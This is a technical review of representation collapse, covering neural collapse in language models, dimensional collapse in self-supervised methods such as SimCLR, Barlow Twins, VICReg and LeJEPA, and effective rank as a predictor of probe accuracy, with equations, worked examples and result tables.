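Ambiguous contexts, which can be followed by more than one token, keep language models from collapsing fully. In one dataset of stories, for example, more than half open with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three quarters of these. Suppose that one context precedes "cat" and "dog" equally often, a second always precedes "cat" and a third always precedes "dog". Full collapse would give the first two contexts the same representation because both can precede "cat", and the first and third the same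 representation because both can precede "dog". All three would then share one representation, and the model could do no better than give each word a probability of 50%. If the contexts are equally common, its average loss would be 0.69, while a model that keeps them apart can reach 0.23.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, worked out what replaces full collapse. If tokens $z$ and $z'$ can both follow context $j$, with probabilities $p_z$ and $p_{z'}$, the lowest possible loss requires

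$$(w_z-w_{z'})\cdot h_j=\log\frac{p_z}{p_{z'}}$$

If one token follows a context 75% of the time and another follows it 25% of the time, the model's scores for the two tokens must differ by 1.10 to match those probabilities. A context that the same two tokens follow equally often needs a difference of 0, so the two contexts cannot have identical representations. The theory predicts that the representations will still point in almost the same direction late in training, because the part that depends only on which tokens are possible keeps growing. A four-layer transformer trained on a simplified version of TinyStories with a 104-token vocabulary behaved this way. But the theory requires representations to have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and those of real language models have fewer.

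However, long contexts almost never occur twice, so nearly every one has a single next token in the training data. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) therefore trained transformers on artificial languages in which each context has exactly one answer. In the simplest language, large enough models approached a simplex after 10,000 epochs. Ordinary language models train for a few epochs at most, so they have to predict well on contexts they have not seen, where several continuations are plausible. Short training is part of why ambiguity still matters.

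### Partial collapse in 230 small models

Wu and Papyan trained 230 transformers with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, varying width from 64 to 1,024 units and depth from 1 to 12 layers. Most trained for 1, 3 or 10 epochs, with a weight decay of 0.0005 or 0.1. Since a simplex was impossible, they adapted the measures of collapse. For NC1, they averaged the following ratio over pairs of tokens:

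$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^4}$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of token $c$'s contexts around their mean $\mu_c$. For NC2, they measured how evenly the directions of the class means spread over a sphere. For NC3, they measured how much the cosine between a token's weights and its class mean varies from token to token. NC4 is the share of validation tokens on which the model and the nearest-mean rule agree.

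All four measures improved with model size and training, and the stronger weight decay produced more collapse. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in validation loss that each measure accounts for. The last two columns come from 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data.

| Measure | $R^2$, all models | $R^2$, identical size | p-value, identical size |
|---|---|---|---|
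| Variation within tokens (NC1) | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Even spread of class means (NC2) | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Uniform alignment with weights (NC3) | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Agreement with nearest mean (NC4) | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

The high values in the first column are weak evidence, because anything that changes steadily with model size will correlate with the loss. Comparing models of identical size is a better test. Wu and Papyan did this for seven measures, so a cautious significance threshold is 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The spread of the means and the agreement with the nearest mean pass easily, but variation within tokens does not. The test covered only one small architecture, trained for one epoch.

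Collapse was also far from complete. Even in the best cases, the model and the nearest-mean rule agreed on only about 30% of tokens, whereas their disagreement approached zero in the image classifiers that Papyan and colleagues studied. The average cosine between a token's weights and its class mean showed no meaningful trend with size.

### Three places where variance can lie

Abrahao measured how much variation remains in 14 larger models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The measurements cover tokens that occur at least 50 times in a set of Wikipedia articles, and the layer just before the last. A clustering algorithm grouped the tokens into ten broad categories by their class means. The total variance then splits exactly into three parts:

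$$\underbrace{\sum_c n_c\sigma_c^2}_{\text{context}}+\underbrace{\sum_c n_c\lVert\mu_c-m_{k(c)}\rVert^2}_{\text{token}}+\underbrace{\sum_k N_k\lVert m_k-\mu_G\rVert^2}_{\text{category}}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of contexts that token $c$ follows, $m_{k(c)}$ is the mean of its category, $N_k$ is the number of contexts in category $k$ and $\mu_G$ is the overall mean.

Suppose that representations have one dimension and that each token appears in two contexts. One category contains "cat", at 5 and −1, and "dog", at 3 and −3. The other contains "red", at 3 and −3, and "blue", at 1 and −5. The token means are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and the category means are 1 and −1. The variance is 9 between contexts of the same token, 1 between tokens in the same category and 1 between categories, so context accounts for 82% of the total.

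Real models divide their variance in much the same way. The last column gives the ratio $V$ of Galanti and colleagues, calculated between categories. Lower values mean stronger collapse.

| Model | Context | Token | Category | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 4.62 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.0% | 6.4% | 9.6% | 4.58 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 8.05 |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 9.91 |
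| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% | 2.55 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.8% | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% | 5.08 |

In 13 of the models, context accounts for 79% to 91% of the variance and category for 4% to 12%. The exception is GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie almost on one line. Raising the number of tokens from about 500 to about 25,000 hardly changed these shares.

Even the small category share may overstate how distinct the categories are, because a clustering algorithm finds groups in any stretched cloud of points. Abrahao compared the clusters with random regroupings of the same tokens. Artificial clouds with the same covariance but no linguistic structure showed 57% to 92% as much separation as the real models.

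### A lower bound on variation within a category

Abrahao also proves that a category cannot shrink to a point if the choice between its tokens depends on the context. The proof covers categories of two tokens. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives the first token in a particular context, once the category is known, and let $\bar q$ be its average over contexts. The conditional information $I$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from $\bar q$, which measures how much the context reveals about the choice. If the two tokens' weight vectors are at most $R$ apart, the variance $D$ within the category satisfies

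$$D\ge\frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I$$

The proof has three steps. First, information requires $q$ to vary, with a variance of at least $\bar q(1-\bar q)I$. Second, $q$ is a sigmoid of the difference between the two scores, and a sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, so the variance of the score difference is at least 16 times that of $q$. Third, the score difference is the dot product of $h$ with a vector no longer than $R$, so its variance is at most $R^2D$.

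For example, suppose the category contains "he" and "she", and the model gives "he" a probability of 90% in half of the contexts and 10% in the other half. Then $\bar q=0.5$, $I=0.37$ and $D$ must be at least $1.47/R^2$. If the model gave "he" 90% in every context, $I$ and the bound would both be zero, because the last layer's weights can express a fixed preference by themselves.

The theorem in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* does not rule out collapse within tokens, despite the paper's title. If every context of "he" sat at one point and every context of "she" at another, the distance between those points could provide all the variance the bound requires. The bound also depends on $R$, so a model can satisfy it with smaller representations and larger weights. The bound therefore cannot explain why context accounts for 79% to 91% of the variance.

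The experiments support a link between conditional information and the smaller token part. Abrahao estimated the conditional information for each category in four models and compared it with the spread of the token means. The correlation was positive for all 16 combinations of model and grouping. With 50 categories per model, the pooled correlation was 0.755 after controlling for the category's frequency, its number of tokens and the entropy of its token frequencies. The context part showed no consistent relationship with conditional information.

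This correlation may partly follow from a model's own geometry, since a model whose token means lie far apart tends to make different predictions in different contexts. But the information measured in one model also predicted the spread in another in all 12 pairings, with a median rank correlation of 0.76 for categories based on parts of speech. The correlation therefore reflects the language as well as the geometry of one model.

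### Structure that overshoots and partly returns

Collapse in image classifiers strengthens late in training. To see what happens in language models, Abrahao applied the same split to saved copies of the Pythia models, keeping the categories fixed:

1. For the first 16 training steps, the category share stayed at about 3%.
2. Between steps 32 and 64 it rose severalfold, and it peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps.
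3. By steps 4,000 to 32,000 it had fallen to about 6%, while the context share had grown from about 67% to more than 83%.
4. In four of the six model sizes it then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. The largest model recovered only slightly, and Pythia-1B kept declining.

The models' predictions improved throughout. OLMo-2-1B, from another family, followed a similar course. Its category share was 20.1% after 1 billion tokens, 8.3% after 21 billion, 12.4% after 1.3 trillion and 10.8% after 4 trillion. It met three of the four criteria that Abrahao had set in advance, but $V$ did not rise enough after its early minimum to meet the fourth.

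The late recovery could be an artefact, because the categories came from the final model and might fit the later copies best. But categories based on parts of speech, which do not depend on any model, gave the same pattern in OLMo-2, with a peak of 12.8%, a minimum of 5.0% and a recovery to 8.4%.

The artificial languages in Zhao and colleagues (2026) show the same early rise. In the first language, each label combines a colour and a shape. The representations first grouped by shared colour or shape, although the labels had nothing in common, and then moved towards a simplex that ignored these similarities. Real models kept some category structure, perhaps because they never reach the end of training and the categories still help to predict tokens in new contexts.

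### A measure that depends on length

Wu and Papyan's ratio for NC1 divides by the fourth power of the distance, whereas $V$ divides by the second. If all the representations become twice as long, the variances and squared distances both grow fourfold, so $V$ stays the same. The fourth power of the distance grows sixteenfold, so their ratio falls to a quarter of its value, although the geometry has not changed.

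An earlier version of Abrahao's paper used the fourth power for categories and reported that collapse was 145 times stronger in the largest Pythia model than in the smallest. Abrahao now attributes a factor of 64 to the eightfold difference in width, assuming that lengths grow in proportion to width. If each unit kept the same variance, lengths would instead grow as the square root of width, and the factor would be 8. Recalculating with the ordinary $V$ doesn't depend on this assumption, and the trend then disappears or slightly reverses.

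The same objection applies to the 2024 models, because Wu and Papyan found that the models' class means grew longer with width and training. Larger models also had lower validation loss, so this growth alone could produce much of the $R^2$ of 0.92. Wu and Papyan's measure of whether class means are equally long has a similar flaw. It divides the standard deviation of the log lengths by the average log length, so lengthening every mean by the same factor can lower it.

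This objection does not affect the other links, because the spread of the means and their alignment with the weights depend only on directions, and lengthening every representation equally does not change which class mean is nearest. The models of identical size also had the same width, although differences in representation length between them could still have affected the weak result for NC1. Abrahao's analysis shows that NC1 is unreliable across sizes, but it doesn't show that the trend in the 2024 models would vanish under $V$, and nobody has reported that recalculation. The variance shares in larger models give little reason to expect a trend with size. In the Pythia family, the token and category parts together make up 9% to 20% of the variance and do not rise consistently with size.

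Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, provide a test that does not depend on length. In a transformer, attention heads add to each token's representation a weighted average of the representations around it. Zhang and Papyan replaced some heads with versions that use the difference between a token's representation and that average. In a model with 1.45 billion parameters, this raised the share of variance that lies between next-token classes. Replacing every head lowered validation loss by 0.9%, from 0.6850 to 0.6790 bits per byte. The result links collapse to lower loss at a fixed model size, but it cannot show that collapse caused the improvement, because the change affects much more than collapse.

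### Noise or stored context

The variation between tokens of the same category is mostly useful information, given its link with how much the context matters. The much larger variation among the contexts of a single token is harder to judge. The "cat" and "dog" example shows that some of it is necessary. Unlike an image classifier with few classes, a language model with more tokens than dimensions generally has no directions that leave every score unchanged. The variation therefore changes the predictions, but may not always improve them.

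Networks can also represent structure that their task doesn't require. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial languages in which the next token could depend on a word, on its grammatical class and on the particular combination of the two. When the combination had no effect of its own, the ReLU networks often still represented something specific to it. This unneeded structure made up only about 0.6% of the structure measured in the widest networks, so it doesn't justify dismissing the rest as noise.

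Low collapse is therefore not a sign that a language model is poor or unfinished. The Pythia models had their lowest $V$ between steps 256 and 1,000, so choosing the most collapsed checkpoint would mean picking one that had barely begun to learn. Comparisons are more informative between models of the same size, trained on the same text for the same time and scored with a measure that ignores length. Even then, Wu and Papyan's best measures accounted for only about half of the variation in validation loss.

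## Dimensional collapse in self-supervised learning

Self-supervised methods lack the labels that keep classes apart in neural collapse. Many of them train an encoder network to give matching outputs for two altered copies, or views, of each input. If training succeeds, the output keeps the information the views share, such as the object in a photograph.

The simplest loss for this task is the average squared distance between the outputs $z_i$ and $z_i'$ for the two views of input $i$:

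$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert^2$$

A constant encoder, which gives every input the same output, is useless but has zero loss. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, prove that it remains a perfect solution even when a second loss trains the network to predict the representations of hidden parts of the image.

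Training does reach this solution. In a time-series experiment in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026), an encoder with nothing to prevent complete collapse produced outputs with a standard deviation of 0.000. A classifier on top of it averaged 31.3% accuracy, compared with 54.1% for one on an encoder with random weights.

### What contrastive losses prevent

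Contrastive methods rule out the constant solution by also pushing different inputs apart. A typical loss for input $i$ is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{-\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert^2/2}}{e^{-\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert^2/2}+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2/2}}$$

With 256 images in a batch, the constant encoder now has a loss of $\log256\approx5.5$, while an encoder that maps views of the same image close together and different images far apart has a loss near zero.

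But the images can be far apart without using many dimensions. If the encoder places all 256 images along a single line, with neighbours 5 units apart, and gives both views of each image the same output, the loss is below 0.00001. Many methods rescale outputs to length 1, which rules out this extreme case, but the loss still rewards distance between images rather than the number of directions they use.

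Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, found that dimensional collapse does occur in contrastive training. They trained SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, on ImageNet for 100 epochs and computed the singular values of the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional outputs. Some of the 128 values were close to zero.

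The push between images also weakens as their outputs become more alike, which is when it is most needed. Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out that every other image then looks equally close, so the loss has no preferred direction in which to separate them. In their experiments with a small vision transformer, a contrastive network reached 51.6% accuracy without an explicit penalty against collapse and 55.0% with one.

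### When the views vary more than the images

Jing and colleagues identified two causes of dimensional collapse. They studied a linear encoder, $z=Wx$, whose views differ by random noise. Under gradient flow, the contrastive loss changes the weights at the rate

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=WX,\qquad X=\hat\Sigma_0-\hat\Sigma_1$$

Here $\hat\Sigma_0$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between images, and $\hat\Sigma_1$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between two views of one image. Pushing images apart strengthens the weights along directions in which images differ, and matching views weakens them along directions in which views differ. If $X$ stays fixed, the solution is $W(t)=W(0)\,e^{Xt}$, so the weights decay to zero along every direction in which the views vary more than the images.

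Take two input directions and start with a weight of 0.1 on each. Along the first, images have a variance of 1 and views 0.2, so $X$ has the value 0.8. Along the second, images also have a variance of 1 but views have 1.5, so the value is −0.5. At time 4 the weights are

$$0.1\,e^{3.2}\approx2.45\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.1\,e^{-2}\approx0.0135$$

If the inputs vary equally in both directions, the second direction now contributes 0.003% of the output's variance, so the two-dimensional output is nearly a line. If the view variance had been 0.5 instead of 1.5, the second weight would have grown to 0.74.

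The strength of the alterations is a design choice. For example, if random recolouring changes colours more than they differ between photographs, an encoder could lose the directions that carry colour, which would hurt a later task such as telling flowers apart. The theorem covers only one linear layer with a fixed $X$. Jing and colleagues expect strong alterations to matter in nonlinear networks too, but there the threshold depends on more than variances.

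### Why stacked layers favour few directions

Deep networks lose dimensions even when the alterations are mild. Jing and colleagues explain this with two linear layers, $z=W_2W_1x$. During training the matrix $W_1W_1^\top-W_2^\top W_2$ stays constant. As both sets of weights grow, this fixed difference matters less and less, and the two layers line up, so that the directions in which $W_1$ writes become those from which $W_2$ reads. Each aligned direction then has one strength in each layer, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, which change at the rates

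$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt}=\sigma_1\sigma_2^2\,g,\qquad\frac{d\sigma_2}{dt}=\sigma_2\sigma_1^2\,g$$

where $g$ is the value of $X$ along that direction. Each layer's growth depends on the strength of the other, so directions that start strong grow disproportionately fast.

Suppose that two directions both have $g=1$ and that each has the same strength in both layers. The product $m=\sigma_1\sigma_2$ is the factor by which the network stretches the input, and it follows $m(t)=m_0/(1-2m_0t)$. Starting from 0.04 and 0.01:

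| Time | Stretch, direction A | Stretch, direction B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 16 |
| 12 | 1.000 | 0.013 | 76 |

In a single layer, both stretches would grow by the same factor, so their ratio would stay at 4. In a real network, once the strong directions separate the images, the loss is low and little gradient remains to strengthen the weak directions. Jing and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulation with two 16-by-16 weight matrices, where the few smallest strengths stayed far below the others. The alignment theorem assumes that the final strengths are all different and that $X$ is positive in every direction.

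### The projector

Most self-supervised methods put a small network, the projector, between the encoder and the loss, and discard it after training. The encoder's output is the representation that later tasks use, and the projector's output is the embedding that the loss compares. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), methods lose dimensions to different degrees in the embedding, but not in the representation.

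Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR with different projectors and fitted a linear probe to the 2,048-dimensional representations of a ResNet50:

| Projector | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two layers with a non-linearity | 66.5% |
| One trainable linear layer | 61.1% |
| One linear layer that can only rotate | 52.2% |
| None | 51.5% |

Without a projector, the representation itself collapsed. A projector that can only rotate helped very little, probably because it cannot weaken any direction, so the encoder has to. Jing and colleagues concluded that a linear projector needs only to pass on some directions and drop the rest. Their method, DirectCLR, has no projector and applies the loss to only part of the representation, and it reached 62.7%. The remaining entries still learn useful features because the last block of a ResNet adds its input to its output. Jing and colleagues acknowledge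 that their theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear projector works better.

### One spectrum, several causes

Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, removed the projector from SimCLR and found that the spectrum of the encoder's last layer fell sharply, while that of the layer before it hardly changed. The rank therefore drops in whichever layer the contrastive loss is applied to, which is the encoder's last layer when there is no projector.

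They also list four ways in which a direction of the output can end up with almost no variance:

- The last layer's weights along that direction have shrunk.
- The last layer reads from a direction that the layer before it barely writes to.
- The layers together read from a direction in which their input barely varies.
- The data themselves vary in only a few directions.

A layer's output can have a weak direction because the layer reads a weak input direction or because it gives a strong one a small weight, and the output spectrum can be the same in both cases. Suppose that a layer supplies three independent directions with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.01, and that the next layer has two outputs. If the next layer reads one strong and one weak direction, each with a weight of 1, its outputs have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. If it reads both strong directions but gives the second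 a weight of 0.01, the standard deviations are the same. The two cases need different repairs. Manna and colleagues use this argument against WeRank, an earlier method that regularises the whole network on the assumption that low-rank weights in earlier layers cause the collapse.

The ambiguity is limited because they also prove that if the last layer's input varies substantially in every direction, only that layer's weights can cause a complete loss. The proofs leave out non-linearities, normalisation and residual connections.

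One remedy is to add the penalty $\lVert WW^\top-I\rVert^2$ to the last layer only, which keeps its weights from shrinking along any output direction. On ImageNet-100 without a projector, the penalty raised SimCLR's accuracy from 45.8% to 46.8%, while the same kind of penalty on the whole encoder lowered it to 44.7%. The differences are small, and shrinking weights are only one of the four causes.

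### Decorrelating the embedding

Other methods prevent collapse without pushing images apart. *Barlow Twins*, by Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), compares units instead of images. For a batch of images indexed by $b$, it computes the correlation between unit $j$ on the first views and unit $k$ on the second, with each unit centred on its batch average:

$$C_{jk}=\frac{\sum_b z_{b,j}\,z'_{b,k}}{\sqrt{\sum_b z_{b,j}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b z_{b,k}'^2}}$$

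The loss pushes this matrix towards the identity:

$$\sum_j(1-C_{jj})^2+\lambda\sum_j\sum_{k\ne j}C_{jk}^2$$

The first term is smallest when each unit's responses to the two views are perfectly correlated, which a constant unit cannot achieve because it correlates with nothing. The second penalises units that carry the same information. If two units are copies that match perfectly across views, they add nothing to the first term but $2\lambda$ to the second.

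Both the matching term and the decorrelation term of the loss are necessary. A ResNet-50 trained for 300 epochs reached 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet with the full loss and 57.3% without the decorrelation term. Without the matching term it scored 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. With longer training, the full method reached 73.2%, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR and 76.5% for a network trained with labels.

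Decorrelation methods such as Barlow Twins still need a projector. Manna and colleagues found that without one, the encoder's spectrum collapsed even more under Barlow Twins than under SimCLR.

VICReg, which Bardes, Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, controls variance and correlation separately. It adds two penalties to the squared distance between views:

$$v(Z)=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\big(0,\ 1-\sqrt{\Sigma_{jj}+\varepsilon}\big)\qquad c(Z)=\frac1d\sum_{j\ne k}\Sigma_{jk}^2$$

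$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the $d$ embedding units over the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. A unit adds nothing to the variance term $v$ while its standard deviation is at least 1, and adds more as its standard deviation falls below 1, which rules out complete collapse. The covariance term $c$ is the DeCov penalty up to a constant factor, and the variance term stops the network from lowering $c$ by shrinking its activations.

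Both methods rely on statistics from a single batch, which is a problem when only a few large inputs fit in memory. In a batch of two images, any two units that vary have a correlation of 1 or −1, whatever the network has learned. Almpanakis and Kreshuk therefore keep a learnable vector for every training image. They push these vectors apart across the whole data set and pull each image's views towards its own vector, so the method works even with one image per batch.

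### Stop-gradient with a predictor

A third group of methods has no term against collapse at all. They train an encoder $E$ and a small predictor $P$ to match the output of a second encoder $\bar E$:

$$\big\lVert P(E(x))-\text{sg}\big(\bar E(x')\big)\big\rVert^2$$

The stop-gradient, sg, treats the target as a constant when the update is computed. The second encoder is usually a slowly moving average of the first. A constant output still gives zero loss, so these methods work only if training moves away from it.

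De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, worked out when it does. They considered a linear network close to collapse, where each direction behaves independently. In the simplest case, where the target uses the full input, the encoder weight $w$ along one direction follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=p\,c\,\bar w-p^2a\,w$$

where $\bar w$ is the target encoder's weight, $p$ the predictor's weight, $a$ the variance of the partly hidden input, and $c$ its covariance with the full input. The first term drives growth and the second causes decay. Since $\bar w$ follows $w$, the direction grows if $c/(pa)$ is above 1 and dies if it is below. With $a=c=1$, a predictor weight of 0.5 gives a ratio of 2 and the direction grows. A weight of 2 gives a ratio of 0.5, and the direction collapses. The number of directions above the threshold also limits the rank that can emerge.

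Experiments with more than 800 networks trained on tabular data confirmed the predicted boundary. The analysis describes how networks escape collapse early in training, so it does not guarantee a high rank at the end.

A stop-gradient alone does not prevent dimensional collapse. Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Diffusion As Self-Distillation*, trained an encoder together with an image generator that served as the predictor. Without a stop-gradient, the effective rank of the encoder's output fell to nearly 1. With one, it still fell, though more slowly, because the predictor's output contained random noise and so had a higher rank than the target. When they changed the task so that the predictor had to remove the noise, the rank rose. This supports Zhuo and colleagues' earlier account that training is stable if the predictor's output has a lower effective rank than the target. Fitting the target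 then raises the encoder's rank, and the rank of the slow copy follows.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues argue that keeping a slow-moving average of the encoder's weights cannot guarantee that the encoder avoids collapse, because if the encoder settles into a collapsed state, the average does too.

### Matching a Gaussian

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the representation of one view or hidden part of an input from that of another. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) proposes training such networks without a stop-gradient, a predictor or a second encoder. Its method penalises embeddings whose distribution departs from an isotropic Gaussian, which has equal variance in every direction.

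Balestriero and LeCun argue for embeddings with equal variance along every axis because later tasks are not known in advance. If a linear probe is fitted by least squares, the total variance of its coefficients is proportional to $\sum_k1/\lambda_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is the embedding's variance along axis $k$. Two axes with variance 1 give a sum of 2, and axes with variances 1.9 and 0.1 give 10.5. But rescaling an axis doesn't change the predictions of plain least squares, so a larger sum means less certain coefficients but not necessarily less certain predictions. With a penalty on large coefficients, scale does affect predictions, and Balestriero and LeCun prove that an uneven embedding then always has some task on which the probe is more biased than it would be with an even one.

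Comparing distributions directly is hard in hundreds of dimensions, so their penalty, SIGReg, projects the embeddings onto $K$ random directions $a_k$ and checks each projection. For a batch of $N$ embeddings it is

$$\frac{N}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\int w(t)\,\Big|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\,\mathrm{i}t\,a_k\cdot z_i}-e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2dt$$

The sum over $i$ is the characteristic function of the projected batch, which fully describes its distribution, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian. The weight $w(t)$ keeps the integral finite. If every embedding is zero, the batch's characteristic function equals 1 everywhere and the penalty is large. If the projections in every direction match a standard Gaussian, so does the full distribution of embeddings. The largest network in the main result, a ViT-H/14, reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe.

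### Collapse that the penalty misses

In practice, the SIGReg penalty can miss dimensional collapse. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) built batches of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions, confined each batch to a smaller subspace and adjusted the embeddings to minimise SIGReg. The statistical test behind the penalty accepted every batch that spanned 48 dimensions and 90% of those that spanned only 32.

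The reason is sampling noise. If $r$ of $d$ directions carry all the variance, the variance of a projection differs from one random direction to another, and these differences themselves have a variance of

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}$$

which is 0.010 for $r=48$ and $d=64$. But the measured variance of $N$ samples from a true Gaussian also fluctuates, with a variance of about $2/N$, or 0.008 for 256 samples. The two are too close to tell apart. More random projections do not help, since neither number depends on $K$. With 1,024 samples the noise falls to 0.002, and the test rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

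The weakness also shows in training, where the participation ratio of LeJEPA embeddings stayed far below the number of dimensions throughout. Part of the cause may be a conflict between the loss's matching term and its isotropic Gaussian target. When all views of an image have the same embedding length $\rho_i$, the matching term is proportional to $\sum_i\rho_i^2D_i$, where $D_i$ measures how much the directions of the views disagree. This term favours short embeddings for ambiguous images, but length and direction are independent in an isotropic Gaussian.

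Das and Chaudhari therefore match the lengths of image embeddings and the angles between them separately, and let length depend on direction. On ImageNet-100, accuracy was 78.9% with SIGReg, 80.0% when they matched lengths and angles and also required length to be independent of direction, and 81.0% when they dropped the independence requirement, so the best embedding may not be Gaussian. They also found that LeJEPA's accuracy on this dataset varied by up to 7.7 points with the weight of the penalty, although Balestriero and LeCun describe the method as stable across such settings.

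Preventing collapse does not guarantee useful features either. In the time-series experiment, every positive SIGReg weight kept the effective rank between 108 and 115 and raised classification accuracy to about 60%. But the trained encoder had a larger error than the random one on all five forecasting tasks.

Other failures escape the usual checks. *JEPA Policy* (2026) trains robots to predict both their next actions and the representation of what follows. Without the loss on actions, the effective rank fell from 181 to 24 of 384 dimensions. Training still appeared successful, because the prediction loss fell by 97.7% within 1,000 steps and a test matched predictions to their correct targets 97.6% of the time, compared with 52.5% in a normal run. In *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026), a network for graphs used many dimensions overall but gave all inputs in a hidden category the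 same representation. Measures of overall rank cannot detect this failure, which resembles neural collapse without labels.

### Why text is harder

Collapse is a particular problem for JEPAs trained on text. A network trained with squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible targets. Suppose that "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely to fill a gap, and that their representations are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The best prediction is $(0.5,0.5)$, which represents neither word, and the squared error stays at 0.5 however long training lasts. An encoder that gives both words the same representation reduces the error to zero. Ambiguity therefore encourages collapse in JEPAs, whereas a model that predicts word probabilities can give each word a probability of 50%. Dinh and Vo argue that the problem is smaller for images because the surrounding pixels usually narrow down what a hidden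 patch can contain.

They tested this by training comparable JEPAs on 100,000 images and 100,000 sentences. In the text model, an estimate of how much the context reveals about the hidden words stayed low from early on. Training became unstable at step 9,340, and the effective rank on held-out sentences later fell from about 4.7 to 1.6. This order of events fits their explanation and recurred in five runs on different samples of text. But the image model's effective rank was also below 5, out of 1,280 dimensions, so low rank alone did not distinguish the working model from the failing one.

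The text model's representations did no better than chance on later tasks, scoring 50.0% on classifying film reviews with two possible labels and 33.3% on a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, which predicts probabilities for hidden words, scored 81.9% and 59.7% on these tasks. Barlow Twins, trained on sentences with hidden words, scored 64.3% and 45.6%.

BYOL, which uses a stop-gradient and a predictor, also fell to about chance when the views had hidden words, but it reached 61.8% and 44.0% when one view was the original sentence and the other had some words replaced. Replacing words leaves fewer gaps with several possible answers than hiding them does.

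Dinh and Vo doubt that SIGReg would solve the problem. It controls how representations spread over the whole data set, but not how widely the possible targets spread for a given context, so the embeddings could be perfectly Gaussian and still unpredictable. They did not train a text model with SIGReg. Two recent systems that apply a JEPA loss to text, LLM-JEPA and DLLM-JEPA, also keep an ordinary language-modelling loss.

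## Effective rank as a predictor of accuracy and robustness

A self-supervised network can reach a low training loss with useless representations, so the loss is a poor guide to which training run worked best. Researchers usually compare runs by the accuracy of a linear probe, which needs labels. If high effective rank reliably went with high accuracy, they could compare runs without labels.

### Choosing settings by rank

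Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed doing this with effective rank, computed from the singular values of the embeddings. Their argument starts from the probe, which computes $P=ZW+\mathbf 1b^\top$ from embeddings $Z$. Multiplying by $W$ cannot raise the rank of $Z$. If $Y$ is the table of correct labels and $P$ has rank $R$, then

$$\lVert Y-P\rVert_F^2\ge\sum_{r>R}\sigma_r^2(Y)$$

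where $\sigma_r(Y)$ are the singular values of $Y$ in decreasing order. With 1,000 equally common classes these are all equal, so predictions of rank 100 leave at least 90% of the squared length of $Y$ unexplained.

Low rank limits how far squared error can fall, but it does not limit accuracy in the same way. If 1,000 tightly clustered classes sit at equal distances around a circle, a linear classifier can classify them all correctly using only two dimensions. Such a classifier is fragile, though, because neighbouring classes are very close together.

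The case for RankMe is therefore mostly empirical. Garrido and colleagues trained 110 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with SimCLR, VICReg, DINO (which trains a network to match a slowly changing copy of itself) and two variants of the first two methods. They measured rank at the projector's output on 25,600 images, then fitted probes on ImageNet and ten other data sets. Within one method, higher rank generally went with higher accuracy, most clearly for DINO. But some networks with full rank did badly, and the best VICReg network for recognising car models did not have the highest rank. They conclude that high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and warn against using rank to compare different methods. The correlations above 0.99 that they report are between a network's rank on ImageNet and its rank on other data, not between rank and accuracy.

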